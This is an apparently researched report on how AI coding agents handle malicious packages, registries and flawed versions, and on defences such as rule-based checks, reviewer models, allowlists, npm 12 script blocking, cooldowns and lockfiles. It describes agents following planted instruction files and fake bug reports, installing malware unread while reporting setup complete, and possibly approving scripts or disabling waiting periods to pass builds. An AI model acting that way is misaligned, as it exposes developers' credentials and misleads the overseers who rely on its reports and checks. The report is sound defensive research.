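Bagmar and Saraf suggest that models have seen many misspelled names in security warnings, whereas most projects that add a registry have legitimate reasons. Agents may also avoid an attack without suspecting one. Some installed the private and public packages with separate commands, which can prevent dependency confusion, but they did this to avoid version conflicts.

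No pairing refused a version with a known flaw in any of 270 runs, although the models could describe those flaws when asked directly.

By contrast, in every run, every pairing refused the package recommended in the error message. The agents noticed that the package appeared in neither the manifest nor the setup instructions, and that the project already contained the code it needed. This caution may not extend to other kinds of text, since many agents ran the package recommended in Tenet's fake bug reports.

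In smaller tests with npm and Cargo, agents were also bad at judging sources. Of three models, only Opus 4.8 refused an untrusted registry before the package's code ran, and it did so only when the registry was an external npm registry.

### The same model in a different harness

In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 caught the registry on the same computer in 10 of 10 runs. In Copilot CLI, it caught an identical copy of the project in only 9 of 30 runs (a separate, larger test than the one in the table). Sonnet 4.6 never caught the external registry in Claude Code but always caught it in Copilot CLI. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

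Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first difference to a pause in Claude Code before each command, which gives the model a chance to respond to any warning signs it has noticed. They attribute the second to Copilot CLI's standing instructions, which include security advice and seem to make its models more cautious about unknown websites. The experiment shows that the harness matters, but it doesn't isolate these causes, because the harnesses may differ in other ways. Nobody was there to approve or reject commands during the pause.

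When Opus caught the registry on the same computer, it had downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and read the code. It saw that the code collected secrets and sent them to a server. In a run that failed, Sonnet installed the package without opening it and reported that setup was complete.

These results come from small samples. Each source scenario used a single example, and a pairing that passed 6 of 10 runs could have a true success rate between 31% and 83%.

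### Does it help to warn the agent?

Bagmar and Saraf tested the three Codex models with increasingly specific security advice. With no advice, the models never caught the registry hidden in the dependency file. Detection rose to 33% with a general reminder to be careful, 87% with an instruction to verify names and sources, and 93% with an explicit rule to flag any registry other than PyPI.

The true improvement is probably smaller. There were only 15 runs for each kind of advice, and in the main experiment the same three models caught this registry in 9 of 30 runs with no advice.

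None of this advice helped with flawed versions, which the models installed every time. The researchers then told Sonnet 4.6 to check each version for known flaws, and its detection of one flawed package rose from 2 of 10 runs to all 10. A warning therefore seems to work only against the danger it describes, so its writer has to anticipate the attack.

Asking for a review after the install can still limit the damage. In another test, Sonnet installed a malicious package in all ten runs, and found the problem every time the user then asked for a quick security review. By then the package's code had already run, but the developer would at least know to replace any exposed credentials.

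### A check that applies fixed rules

Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a program of about 400 lines that examines pip install commands in Claude Code before they run. It follows fixed rules instead of relying on a model's judgement. It blocks the command and tells the agent why if it finds any of seven problems:

- a name very close to that of a popular package
- a name that does not exist on PyPI
- a package first published less than 30 days ago
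- a registry other than PyPI or its official test site
- an added registry or flawed version in a dependency file
- a change to the settings file that pip uses
- a version with a known security flaw that a later version fixes.

(Sharma and colleagues' YUL also checks for outdated versions.)

The program caught 10 of the 11 scenarios it was meant for. It missed the one in which an error message recommended a package, because the package was a real one on PyPI and nothing about its name or source was wrong. The models always caught that case but never refused to install a flawed version, so the program and the models each catch cases the other misses.

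The name and source tests raised false alarms for 5 of the 1,000 most-downloaded packages on PyPI. Each had a name one letter away from another package's, as tomli is from toml. That figure excludes the tests for new packages and known flaws, which could raise more alarms. Agents also install less popular packages, and the false-alarm rate could be higher for those.

The researchers tested the program only on the scenarios they had designed it for, so the results don't show how it would handle an unfamiliar attack. It also covers only some ways of installing packages. Some Python tools install the packages listed in a project's files through a command that names none of them, and the program does not check those installs.

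It would probably have missed the takeovers of early 2026 as well. In the first hour after LiteLLM 1.82.8 was uploaded, the name and registry were correct, the package was years old, and no database listed the malicious version. An equivalent program for npm would have missed plain-crypto-js, the malicious dependency in axios, because the install command did not mention it. Bagmar and Saraf recommend that a finished version examine every package the package manager is about to install. That version could have caught plain-crypto-js, which was only a day old, but not LiteLLM.

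### Are newer models better?

Nobody appears to have repeated the study with models released since June 2026. The closest evidence comes from Trajectory Labs, which tested agents against prompt injection for Anthropic in July, running each of 72 scenarios ten times. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 when a second model checked their actions, and an average of 0.09% succeeded without that check. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of attacks succeeded with OpenAI's automated review and 19.03% with full access.

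These results may not carry over to package installs. The attacks aimed at outcomes such as data theft and financial fraud, while an extra registry in a setup guide looks like normal advice. In tests published in October, Codex still usually followed Forever Security's instruction file, which also looked like ordinary guidelines.

### What each check has to go on

If the agent's own judgement is unreliable, a person or another program can make the decision. They have different information when they make it:

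| Who or what decides | Information available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Project files, its training, anything it looks up | Untrusted registries and known flaws |
| A program with fixed rules | Names, sources and versions, plus public databases | A malicious release of a genuine package |
| A person | Usually the command and the task | Other packages the install brings in, and what their code does |
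| A list of approved packages | An earlier decision about a package or version | A malicious update, if the list approves every version |
| A package firewall | Every package requested, its code and any reports about it | Malware that scanners do not recognise |

### People who approve commands

Most approval prompts show a single line with the raw command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a project's setup file, which looks routine but lets any code in that file run. An install request has the same weakness, so nobody could have spotted the axios attack by reading the command.

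A careful reader might notice a misspelling or a strange registry in the command, but not a registry hidden in a dependency file. Bagmar and Saraf did not test people on their scenarios, so they cannot show whether people would do better than agents.

Many developers admit that they don't read agents' permission requests closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third had become less careful over time. In separate interviews, package installation came up as one of the actions that made people more cautious.

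Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% often did so for at least one type. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did.

Knowing about the danger did not seem to make developers more careful. Those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of the others), and how much they used agents did not explain the gap. Wu and colleagues point out that a quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar, low-risk action.

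Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

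The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing human approval with an automated check. However, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an independent experiment that supports the same conclusion, although its participants did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. Those who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, such as reading private messages. Each request described the action in plain language, which made it easier to judge than an install command.

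None of these experiments involved packages, but they suggest that approval works poorly when requests are frequent, and an agent setting up a project can make many. Requests might work better if they were rare and contained more information, such as the full list of new packages and their sources. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests.

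### A second model as the reviewer

Claude Code's "auto mode" has a separate model review the agent's actions. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for several plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, sessions on an Enterprise plan still start with human approval.

Much depends on which package installs the reviewing model allows automatically. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes the default rules from the mode's release in March. These let an agent install packages already listed in the project's manifest, as long as it had not changed the manifest during the session. The permission did not cover package names that the agent chose itself, because of the risk of typosquatting and other supply-chain attacks.

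These rules help when an agent might invent a package name, but they offer less protection when the project's own files are the problem, as in most of Bagmar and Saraf's scenarios. They also don't stop takeovers. Auto mode came out on the day of the first LiteLLM attack, and Willison notes that it would not have protected a project that listed LiteLLM without pinning its version.

### Lists of approved packages

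A company can list in advance the packages its agents may install. This blocks misspelled and invented names without anyone having to recognise them, because they are not on the list. If the list also specifies which registry each package must come from, it prevents dependency confusion. Such a list would have blocked function-color, the package named in the instruction file aimed at Codex, even if nobody had yet identified it as malware.

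The list of approved packages has to include indirect dependencies to be effective, so approving one request from an agent may mean reviewing dozens of names. But a complete list would have blocked axios 1.14.1, because that version added a dependency, plain-crypto-js, that earlier versions did not have.

A list of approved package names would not have stopped LiteLLM 1.82.8 or most of the ChainDrop releases, because the malware was inside packages that companies had good reason to approve. A list of approved exact versions would have blocked those releases until someone reviewed them, but it also delays genuine updates, including security fixes.

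A list also helps only if people are willing to decide in advance. One group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing whether to allow them, forbid them or be asked each time. They chose to be asked in 81% of cases, and then approved two thirds of the requests that went beyond the task. A company might make the same mistake by letting developers approve any package missing from the list with one click.

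The agent must not be able to change the list either. A manifest can serve as a simple approved list, but many agents are allowed to edit it. This is why Claude Code's rule applied only if the agent had not edited the manifest.

### Package firewalls

A package firewall checks each package that a package manager requests and blocks those it classifies as malicious. Several security companies sell them. Unlike a check on the install command, a firewall can examine indirect dependencies and the packages' code. It can also use reports from other customers and researchers.

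No independent test of a commercial package firewall appears to be public. The nearest evidence is *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, whose researchers ran 11 detection tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless package versions. The results for four of the tools show how widely they vary:

| Tool | How it decides | Malicious packages caught | Harmless packages flagged (calculated) |
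|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, without running the code | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with known malware | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| GuardDog | Mainly traces whether sensitive data reaches the network | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| SocketAI | A language model judges the code alone | 44.4% | 0.7% |

Malicious and harmless packages often use the same functions, for example to start a program or contact a server. A tool that flags every such use catches nearly all malware but would block most ordinary installs.

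IntelGuard and SocketAI used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, yet IntelGuard caught more than twice as much malware. The researchers rebuilt SocketAI from its published description and found that it often reversed correct judgements, because one step instructs the model to challenge its earlier conclusions. It also examined no more than 20 files per package. GPT-4.1 mini is far weaker than Opus 4.8, but the comparison suggests that an agent reading a package's code would do better if it had examples of known malware.

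Even a low rate of false alarms adds up when a project has many packages. At GuardDog's rate, an npm project with 84 packages, the average in Arafat's sample, would produce about two false alarms. That might be too many for an agent working alone, but a company can review a package once and record the result. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a 37-day trial of a detector that monitored 1,596 packages used by a large software company. It produced 1.24 false alarms a day, which would take a security team a few minutes to review.

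Some attacks are harder to detect than the overall rates suggest. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* reports that credential theft was among the hardest behaviours to detect, because legitimate login software uses the same functions. About 80% of the malicious packages did not try to avoid detection, so a more careful attacker could evade it more often. Detectors can also become outdated. One machine-learning tool's score fell from 87% to 39% between 2021 and 2023 as malware became simpler and harder to distinguish from ordinary code.

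The malicious releases in a takeover are often available for only a few hours, so a firewall also has to recognise them quickly. The comparison did not measure this speed. GuardDog scans an average package in less than three seconds, so a firewall could scan every new release before allowing anyone to install it. A firewall that waits for reports protects only later users, and in March it would have allowed every install of the malicious LiteLLM versions for more than an hour.

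## Does turning off install scripts remove the danger?

A package manager that blocks install scripts downloads packages but runs their install scripts only if someone has approved them, so it doesn't have to tell good packages from bad ones. Blocking the scripts protects developers from malware that starts during the install, but not from malware that starts when a program loads the package.

### How the default changed

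pnpm, an alternative to npm that uses the same registry, has blocked dependencies' install scripts by default since version 10. That version came out on 7 January 2025, according to blog.stephane-robert.info. Bun, another JavaScript tool that installs packages, also blocks them but makes an exception for about 400 well-known packages. npm's *Make install scripts opt-in*, the proposal behind npm's own change, warns that a takeover of any package on that list would put all Bun users at risk.

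npm's developers rejected a similar proposal in 2021 because it would have disrupted too many projects. Many packages then used install scripts to compile code. Most of the popular ones have since switched to publishing ready-compiled files for each type of computer, which need no script. The developers accepted the new proposal on 8 June 2026 and released npm 12 a month later, on 8 July.

GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) lists what npm 12 refuses unless the user allows it:

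- dependencies' preinstall, install and postinstall scripts
- the automatic compilation of any dependency that contains a binding.gyp file, even if it lists no script
- "prepare" scripts in dependencies that come from Git or from the user's own computer
- any dependency fetched from a Git repository
- any dependency fetched from a web address outside the registry.

The last two rules also cover indirect dependencies. npm 12 still accepts packages from local files and folders.

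Attackers had already used the automatic compilation. *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026) describes several waves of the Miasma campaign in which a small binding.gyp file started the malware. Scanners that looked only for listed scripts missed it.

Git dependencies needed their own rule because they could run code without an install script. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* explains that such a package can contain npm settings that could make npm start a different program in place of Git. A rule about install scripts doesn't cover that program, so npm 12 doesn't fetch the package.

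### How approval works

Suppose a project needs canvas, a drawing package that has to compile code for the computer it runs on. With npm 12, the process has five steps:

1. npm installs canvas, skips its install script, and ends with a list of the packages whose scripts it skipped.
2. The developer asks npm for the packages that still need a decision, and sees the command each script would run.
3. The developer approves or denies each package.
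4. npm records the decisions in package.json, the project's manifest, and the developer saves that file to the shared repository so that they apply to everyone.
5. The developer tells npm to rebuild canvas, because approving a script does not run it.

According to npm's documentation, approval of an install script normally covers only the installed version, so the next version's script stays blocked until someone approves it too. A denial covers every version, and a later command to approve everything doesn't override it. By default, the install succeeds even if npm skips some scripts. A stricter setting makes it fail if any script still needs a decision.

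npm compares each approval with the package it actually fetched, as recorded in the lockfile. It ignores the name inside the package, because a malicious package could claim the name of an approved one.

Approving an exact version leaves a gap if the script downloads something else. In the public discussion of the proposal, one participant pointed out that the server could change the download while the package and its checksum stayed the same, and suggested approving the exact script file instead. JamieMagee (2026), in *[RFC] Make install scripts opt-in*, replied that a script is a command that can start many programs, that checking them all would require a new review after every update, and that people would start approving without reading.

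### Who may write the approvals?

An agent often has to edit package.json to add a dependency, and the approvals for install scripts are in the same file. npm does not check who wrote an approval. The approval appears in the diff, so a reviewer can question it, but by then the agent may have run the script.

An agent will often have a reason to approve a script. If npm skips a package's compilation step, the install succeeds, but the package fails when the tests load it. npm's warning after the install includes the command for approving a package. Running that command and rebuilding the package is the obvious fix for an agent trying to get the tests to pass, and usually the correct one. The agent could also approve every waiting script with a single command. Nobody appears to have measured how often agents do either.

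If the agent decides which install scripts may run, the block is only as reliable as the agent's judgement. Gooding notes that npm's list shows the command each script runs, but not whether the script contacts a server or reads environment variables. The agent would have to open the package's files to find out, as Opus 4.8 did in some of Bagmar and Saraf's tests.

The approvals may also come from a stranger, because npm reads them from the project itself. When an agent sets up a downloaded repository, the scripts that the repository's author approved will run without a warning.

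Under the proposal, npm uses only the first list of approved packages it finds, and it checks the project's manifest before the developer's personal settings. A list in the manifest therefore overrides the developer's own. An older setting turns off all install scripts whatever the manifest contains, but it also blocks the project's own scripts.

A harness can stop the agent from approving scripts itself by requiring a person's consent for approval commands and for edits to that part of the manifest. It also has to check the options on each install command, because one option makes npm run every script regardless of the list. The agent with three permissions could not approve anything under these rules, since it can't edit files or run other commands.

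Few packages still need install scripts, so requests to run them should be rare. That matters because people in Anthropic's experiment became much less careful after dozens of requests.

### Which attacks would npm 12 have stopped?

| Attack | What started the malicious code | Would npm 12's defaults have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|
| axios, March 2026 | An install script in an added dependency | Yes |
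| Nx, August 2025 | An install script in Nx's own packages | Yes, unless the project had approved every version |
| ChainDrop, August 2026 | Install scripts | Yes, with the same exception |
| jscrambler 8.14.0 to 8.17.0, July 2026 | An install script | Yes, with the same exception |
| jscrambler 8.18.0 and 8.20.0, July 2026 | Importing or running the package | No |
| AsyncAPI, July 2026 | Importing the package | No |
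| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Importing the package or starting Python | No, and a similar rule in pip would not have helped |

The axios case is the clearest example of an attack that turning off install scripts would have stopped. No axios code loaded plain-crypto-js, so if its install script had been blocked, the malware would have stayed on the disk without running.

The Nx result depends on how projects approve packages. npm's proposal includes Nx in a sample approval list, so some projects probably allow its scripts. Their approval would have covered the malicious releases if it was for the package name alone, but not if it was for one version.

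In both cases npm 12 would have blocked only the method the attackers chose. They had the right to publish axios and Nx, so they could have put the malware in the packages' ordinary code, where it would have run on import.

### How attackers have responded

The attackers who took over jscrambler first used an install script. In version 8.18.0, they moved the malware into the package's ordinary code, where a scanner that checks only install scripts would not detect it, according to SafeDep's *Official jscrambler npm Package Compromised Across Multiple Releases*. Jscrambler's *Security Incident Postmortem* explains that they had stolen a developer's publishing credentials. npm counted 1,479 downloads of the malicious versions, according to Jscrambler's *Security Advisory*.

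On 14 July 2026, six days after the release of npm 12, attackers published five malicious versions of packages from AsyncAPI, a project for describing how programs exchange messages. None had an install script. Microsoft (2026) found that the malware ran when a program imported one of the packages, and believes the attackers deliberately avoided install scripts to escape detection. The malware gave the attackers remote control of the computer and also contained credential-stealing code, which they had left switched off.

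A package called indexed-btree was even harder to catch. It imitated a genuine package for storing sorted data, and its malware started only when a program stored a value, so a test that only imported the package would not have triggered it. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) reports millions of downloads, though downloads don't measure how many people ran the code.

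The security company Checkmarx sees indexed-btree as a response to npm 12. The timing fits, since the package appeared on 18 June, nine days after GitHub announced the new defaults. But attackers had already used import-time code, for example in LiteLLM in March and in the official Mistral package in May. The jscrambler attackers may have been trying to avoid scanners rather than npm's new rule.

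Attackers also still use install scripts. Raj (2026), in *NPM Malware Compromises keyv and cacheable with 500M+ Weekly Downloads*, reports that ChainDrop's malware ran at install time, four weeks after npm 12 came out. Install scripts evidently still worked on many computers, probably because most people had not yet upgraded.

### What the block still achieves

Blocking install scripts separates downloading a package from running it, so a company can download packages, scan them, and then run the tests somewhere that holds no credentials. It also helps when an agent notices that a package name is wrong only after issuing the install command. If no code runs during the install, the agent can still avoid running the package's code by removing it before running any tests.

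Some packages never run on the developer's computer. For example, a website may load a charting package only in its visitors' browsers. An install script in that package would still run on the developer's computer, with access to their files and credentials. The same goes for indirect dependencies that the project never loads.

The approval list also gives reviewers a record of which packages can run scripts. Each new approval is a single readable line in package.json. Without the list, reviewers have to search the lockfile, and according to npm's proposal, GitHub hides large lockfile changes by default.

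The benefit is smaller for an agent that tests each new package straight away, since the tests may load its code.

### What it costs

Several packages that agents often use still need scripts. Gooding lists sharp, which processes images, bcrypt, which protects stored passwords, and the browser-testing tools Cypress, Playwright and Puppeteer. The testing tools use scripts to download a program they need. npm's proposal calls packages that need scripts a small minority, but gives no count.

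Checkmarx's *npm v12 Lifecycle Script Limits* warns that developers who see many prompts to approve install scripts tend to approve them all, perhaps just to get a build working. For build servers, it recommends the stricter setting, which stops the build when a script is unreviewed instead of adding another warning that people ignore.

Approving exact versions takes more work, because every update needs a new decision. ApostropheCMS, which makes software for managing websites, suggests in its upgrade guide that users approve a package by name for all versions. This is convenient, but it also approves the script in any malicious version.

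OpenSourceMalware expects some package authors to replace install scripts with a separate setup command that users run after the install. A person may hesitate before running such a command, but an agent that follows the project's instructions would probably run it as the next step, and npm could not block it.

### Who has adopted the new rules?

Nobody appears to have published figures on how many people use npm 12 or how many projects it broke. How widely npm 12 is used depends largely on when Node.js includes it, and in August Node.js still came with npm 11. Gooding reports that npm's developers have asked to include version 12 in Node 24 and 26, but the Node release team has to agree.

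Some projects have adopted the rules without upgrading. WordPress, the website-building software, has paused its move to npm 12. A proposed change would instead turn on the same defaults in npm 11 and block every dependency's install script. If the change works, it would show that a large project can do without these scripts entirely.

The University of Cambridge's *How to configure and use package managers securely* advises developers to turn off install scripts in general, but notes that a malicious package can still act when it runs. In *A reminder about the turning off of npm install scripts*, a member of the forum for Node-RED, a visual programming tool, urges add-on developers to find alternatives to install scripts.

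### Python and Rust

pip has no equivalent of npm's approval process for source distributions. The closest option is to accept only wheels and make exceptions for named packages, which together work much like an approval list. The exceptions apply to a package's name, so they also cover any malicious version published later.

Refusing source distributions prevents any build code from running during an install, but an agent may remove the restriction when a package without a wheel fails to install. The harness has to prevent this, as with npm's approvals.

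Wheels are not completely safe to install, though. Before version 25.0, pip had a flaw that let a malicious wheel replace part of pip and run code at the end of the install. Refusing source distributions also would not have stopped either of the March LiteLLM releases, because neither needed a build step.

Rust projects have fewer options. Cargo normally compiles dependencies from source on the user's computer, and a project cannot turn off a dependency's build script. Packages can also contain macros, small programs that generate code and run inside the compiler. Rust's developers have discussed isolating build scripts since 2018 and an approval list since 2024, but had adopted neither by mid-2026.

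Downloading a Rust package runs none of its code, but an agent that adds one will usually build the project straight away, which runs any build script the package has. To limit the damage from a malicious script, developers have to restrict what the build can reach.

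## Do waiting periods, lockfiles and signed releases help?

A malicious release of a popular package usually stays on the registry for only a few hours. Developers can avoid most of these releases by refusing very new versions or by keeping to the exact versions they already use. Neither method requires recognising malware or stopping a package's code from running. Signed releases instead let users check which source code and build process a package came from.

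### How a waiting period works

A waiting period, also called a cooldown, makes the package manager ignore any version younger than a chosen age. If an agent asks for axios without naming a version, the package manager installs the newest version that is old enough. With a one-day wait, an agent that installed axios on 31 March 2026 would have received an earlier, clean release.

To enforce a waiting period, a package manager needs a publication date that the publisher cannot set. Composer's existing date could come from the package's own files, so an attacker could have made a new release look old. *Composer 2.11 Cooldown Policy* (Shocm, 2026) gives this as the reason Composer had no waiting period until version 2.11, which came out on 29 October.

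| Tool | Default wait | What users can set |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm 11 and 12 | 24 hours, with exceptions | Any period |
| Yarn, recent versions | One day | Any period |
| npm 12 | None | A number of days |
| uv (an alternative to pip) | None | A period such as three days |
| pip | None | A cut-off date since version 26.0, with periods planned for 26.1 |
| Composer 2.11 | None | A period |
| Cargo, from Rust 1.100 | None | A period |
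| Dependabot | Three days, except for security fixes | Any period, or none |

Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing updates to a project's packages, has waited three days by default since July, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). JFrog's support notice *ARTIFACTORY* gives the Yarn default and confirms that npm has no wait unless someone configures one.

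pnpm's default is weaker than the table suggests. Kochan, in *pnpm 11.0*, announced the 24-hour wait but left its strict mode off. Release notes from pnpm explain the consequence. If pnpm ends up selecting a version that is too new, it installs that version anyway and adds it to a list of exceptions in the project's settings. This matters for invented package names. A package that an attacker registered this morning has no older version to fall back on, so the default would probably let it through.

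pnpm's strict mode turns on when users set a waiting period themselves, even if they choose the default 24 hours. pnpm then prompts the person at the terminal to approve all the new versions together, or stops the install with an error if nobody is there to answer. An agent working alone would normally get the error. According to npm, its optional waiting period also stops the install if no version is old enough.

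An agent that can edit the project's settings can also shorten the waiting period or add an exception. PyPI recommends setting the waiting period for the whole computer instead of one project, so that it covers every install. Even then, an old package manager may not support the setting. *package manager trends* mentions an Nx post-mortem in which an outdated copy of pnpm ignored the waiting period without warning. npm 12 and pnpm 12 now report an error for unrecognised settings.

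### Is a day long enough?

When pnpm introduced its optional wait, pnpm argued that the registry usually removes malicious versions within an hour. The best-known recent cases took longer, but all of them ended well within a day:

| Malicious release | Time available |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Just under 2 hours |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| axios, March 2026 | About 3 hours |
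| telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| Nx, August 2025 | 4 to just over 5 hours |
| Cline, February 2026 | About 8 hours |

The malware in telnyx went unreported for an hour and 45 minutes, and PyPI automatically quarantined the package almost two hours after the first report. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from researchers it trusts, and with enough of these reports it can block a package without waiting for an administrator.

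A one-day waiting period would have kept out all six releases. It would also have slowed worms such as Shai-Hulud, because a maintainer who waits a day will usually avoid installing the infected version and so will not spread it.

Some malware stays hidden much longer. In 2018, malicious code in a dependency of event-stream, a popular npm package, went unreported for about six weeks, so even a seven-day wait would not have helped. Most people who installed the code had no reason to notice it because it targeted a single Bitcoin wallet app.

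A short wait is also a poor defence against wrong names. The harmless nltk lookalike described earlier was on PyPI for about seven months, and an attacker who registers an invented name can leave it there for weeks before anyone installs it. The waiting period checks the age of a version, which is weak evidence that the package is the one the developer wanted.

### Who finds the malware if everyone waits?

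A waiting period works only if someone else finds the malware first. If victims discover most malware, a wait protects careful users because those who install immediately are harmed first. If everyone waited a day, the malware might go unnoticed for a day longer.

The answer depends on how people find malicious releases. The March attack on LiteLLM supports the objection, since the warnings came from users. But security companies also scan new releases without waiting for a victim, and maintainers may notice a version they did not publish. Gooding (2026) writes in *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* that Cargo's wait is meant to give scanners and maintainers time to do this. npm has scanned packages for malware at publication since July 2026, according to *package manager trends*.

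Attackers could also respond to waiting periods by making their malware do nothing for the first week. That would defeat a wait that relies on victims noticing damage, but it would give scanners more time to examine the code. They would also risk losing the stolen account, or having the maintainer replace the release, before the malware did anything. Waiting periods therefore seem likely to remain useful even if most people adopt them, as long as scanning keeps up.

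A waiting period also delays ordinary updates. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company-wide seven-day rule that refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days. Those that Jurković checked were all normal releases of common tools. Twelve days without a known attack is too short to show how much the rule protects, but the refusals give an idea of how often an agent would have to accept an older version.

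### What a lockfile guarantees

A project with a lockfile gets exactly the same packages it installed last time, including indirect dependencies. The package manager downloads the versions recorded in the lockfile and compares each one's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the recorded checksum.

A build that followed a lockfile from before 24 March 2026 would not have installed the malicious LiteLLM versions. Such a lockfile would also have protected against the axios attack, because it would have listed a clean axios release and would not have included plain-crypto-js.

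The checksum matters because a version number alone does not guarantee a package's contents. A PyPI release can consist of several files, such as wheels for different computers, and a maintainer could once add another file years later. Someone who had pinned only the version number might then have received the new file. *Package manager trends* reports that PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old.

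For the same reason, PyPI warns that a plain list of packages and versions, which pip can produce, is not a lockfile. Package managers have also become stricter about checksums. Since version 11.4, pnpm stops the install by default when a checksum doesn't match, and uv 0.12 no longer accepts packages whose only checksum uses the outdated MD5 method.

### How many LiteLLM installs had no lock?

PyPI used the March attack to estimate how many people install LiteLLM without pinning its version. It reasoned that anyone who had pinned an older version would not have downloaded the malicious ones, so the share of downloads that were malicious gives a rough measure of how many installs took the latest version.

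LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week. The malicious versions were available for 152 minutes, about 1.5% of a week.

| Installs in a normal week | Expected in 152 minutes | Share that 119,000 malicious downloads represent |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million | About 226,000 | 53% |
| 17.5 million | About 264,000 | 45% |
| 20 million | About 302,000 | 39% |

This agrees with PyPI's own estimate of 40 to 50%. But the calculation assumes that installs arrive at a steady rate all week. If those two and a half hours were twice as busy as average, the true share would be about 23%. Security scanners and copies of the registry also download every new release, which inflates the count. The estimate counts downloads rather than projects, so one busy build server without a lockfile could count thousands of times.

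Even if the lower figure is right, a large share of installs would have accepted a release published that morning. PyPI's report does not separate installs by agents from installs by people.

### When an agent adds or updates a package

A lockfile records versions that have already been chosen, so it has no entry for a package that an agent is adding for the first time. The package manager picks a suitable version from the registry, does the same for any dependencies the project lacks, and writes their versions and checksums into the lockfile. If one of them is malicious, colleagues who install from that lockfile get the same malware. A matching checksum confirms only that a package is the one the agent installed, not that the agent should have installed it.

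Updates have the same problem, since their purpose is to replace the recorded version.

Agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and nearly 350 on some developers' machines, not counting dependencies, according to figures from the security company Bloom reported in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026). The article also gives two to three direct installs a day for developers' machines, which is only 60 to 90 a month, so 350 is probably an extreme. Bloom sells protection against the risks of installing packages, and its figures don't show how many of these packages were new to the project.

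Some agent tools never use a lockfile. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a test by SafeDep in which an agent skill included a script with a harmless dependency but no fixed version. Whoever controlled the dependency could later publish a malicious release, and the agent would fetch it the next time it ran the script. The skill itself would not have changed, so even a perfect review beforehand would have found nothing wrong. Fixing the version would have prevented this and taken almost no effort.

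Lockfiles and waiting periods can also conflict. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes a case where Dependabot updates one package and also records in the lockfile an indirect dependency that is only a few hours old. The build server then checks the lockfile against pnpm's 24-hour wait, and the whole installation fails. pnpm added this check in May 2026 to prevent a lockfile made on a computer with weaker rules from bringing in a version that was too new.

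The build would succeed the next day, once the dependency was old enough. An agent told to fix the build immediately might instead turn off the waiting period, which Kochan describes as a one-line change to a project file.

### The case for newer versions

Old versions carry a different risk, because they may contain flaws that maintainers have since fixed. Coding agents are prone to installing them, since a model can take a version number from training data that is months or years out of date.

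In their November 2026 study, Sharma and colleagues also measured how often agents choose outdated versions. Their harness check, YUL, blocks outdated versions and invented names, and gives the agent the version to use.

Without YUL, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 42 of 146 runs (29%), and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39%). The rates varied greatly by ecosystem:

| Ecosystem | Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
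|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| npm and PyPI | 0 of 30 | 0 of 31 |

GitHub Actions are reusable steps for automated jobs on GitHub. No package manager command adds them, so the agents wrote version labels from memory, sometimes naming version 4 of a step that had reached version 7. Leaving these runs out lowers the rates to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Some of the remaining choices were deliberate, for example when a newer version would not work with the project's old version of Java.

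The agents never chose an outdated version from npm or PyPI, where most of the attacks described above took place. Always choosing the current version exposes them to a malicious release during a takeover.

With YUL installed, the agents ended up on the latest release in 39 of 42 outdated Opus runs and 52 of 54 outdated DeepSeek runs. In 9 of its 30 GitHub Actions runs, DeepSeek suspected that YUL's message was a prompt injection, because the recommended version was newer than any it knew. Opus showed no such suspicion. Claude Code's standing instructions tell the model to treat messages from such checks as coming from the user, while OpenCode presented them as ordinary errors.

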